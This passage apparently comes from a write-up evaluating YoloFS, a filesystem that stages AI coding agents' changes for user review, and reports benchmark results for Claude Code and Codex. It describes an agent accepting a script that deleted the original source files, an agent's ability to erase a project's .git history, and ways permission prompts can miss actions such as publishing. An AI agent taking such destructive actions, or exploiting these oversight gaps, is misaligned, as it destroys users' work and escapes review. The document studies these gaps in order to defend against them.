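In the remaining three tasks with YoloFS, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. The real files were still intact because nobody had committed the changes. The researchers count these tasks as ones the user could correct, but they didn't test whether real users would notice. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

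On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task. Without YoloFS, it succeeded 98% of the time and interrupted the user 0.9 times per task. Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4 interruptions, so the lower rate is not unique to YoloFS. YoloFS also added little delay. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, the main delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

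A separate Git branch is a simpler way for the developer to do the same review, but Git doesn't record changes to ignored files or to anything outside the project. The agent can also delete the `.git` folder that holds the history. For local work that could change files Git doesn't track, a disposable container or a filesystem like YoloFS is safer.

YoloFS, like Claude Code's checkpoints, can't undo a release. It might interrupt `npm publish` when npm tries to read the publish token from the home directory. But the user would see a request to read a settings file, and might not see one if they had already allowed that for `npm install`.
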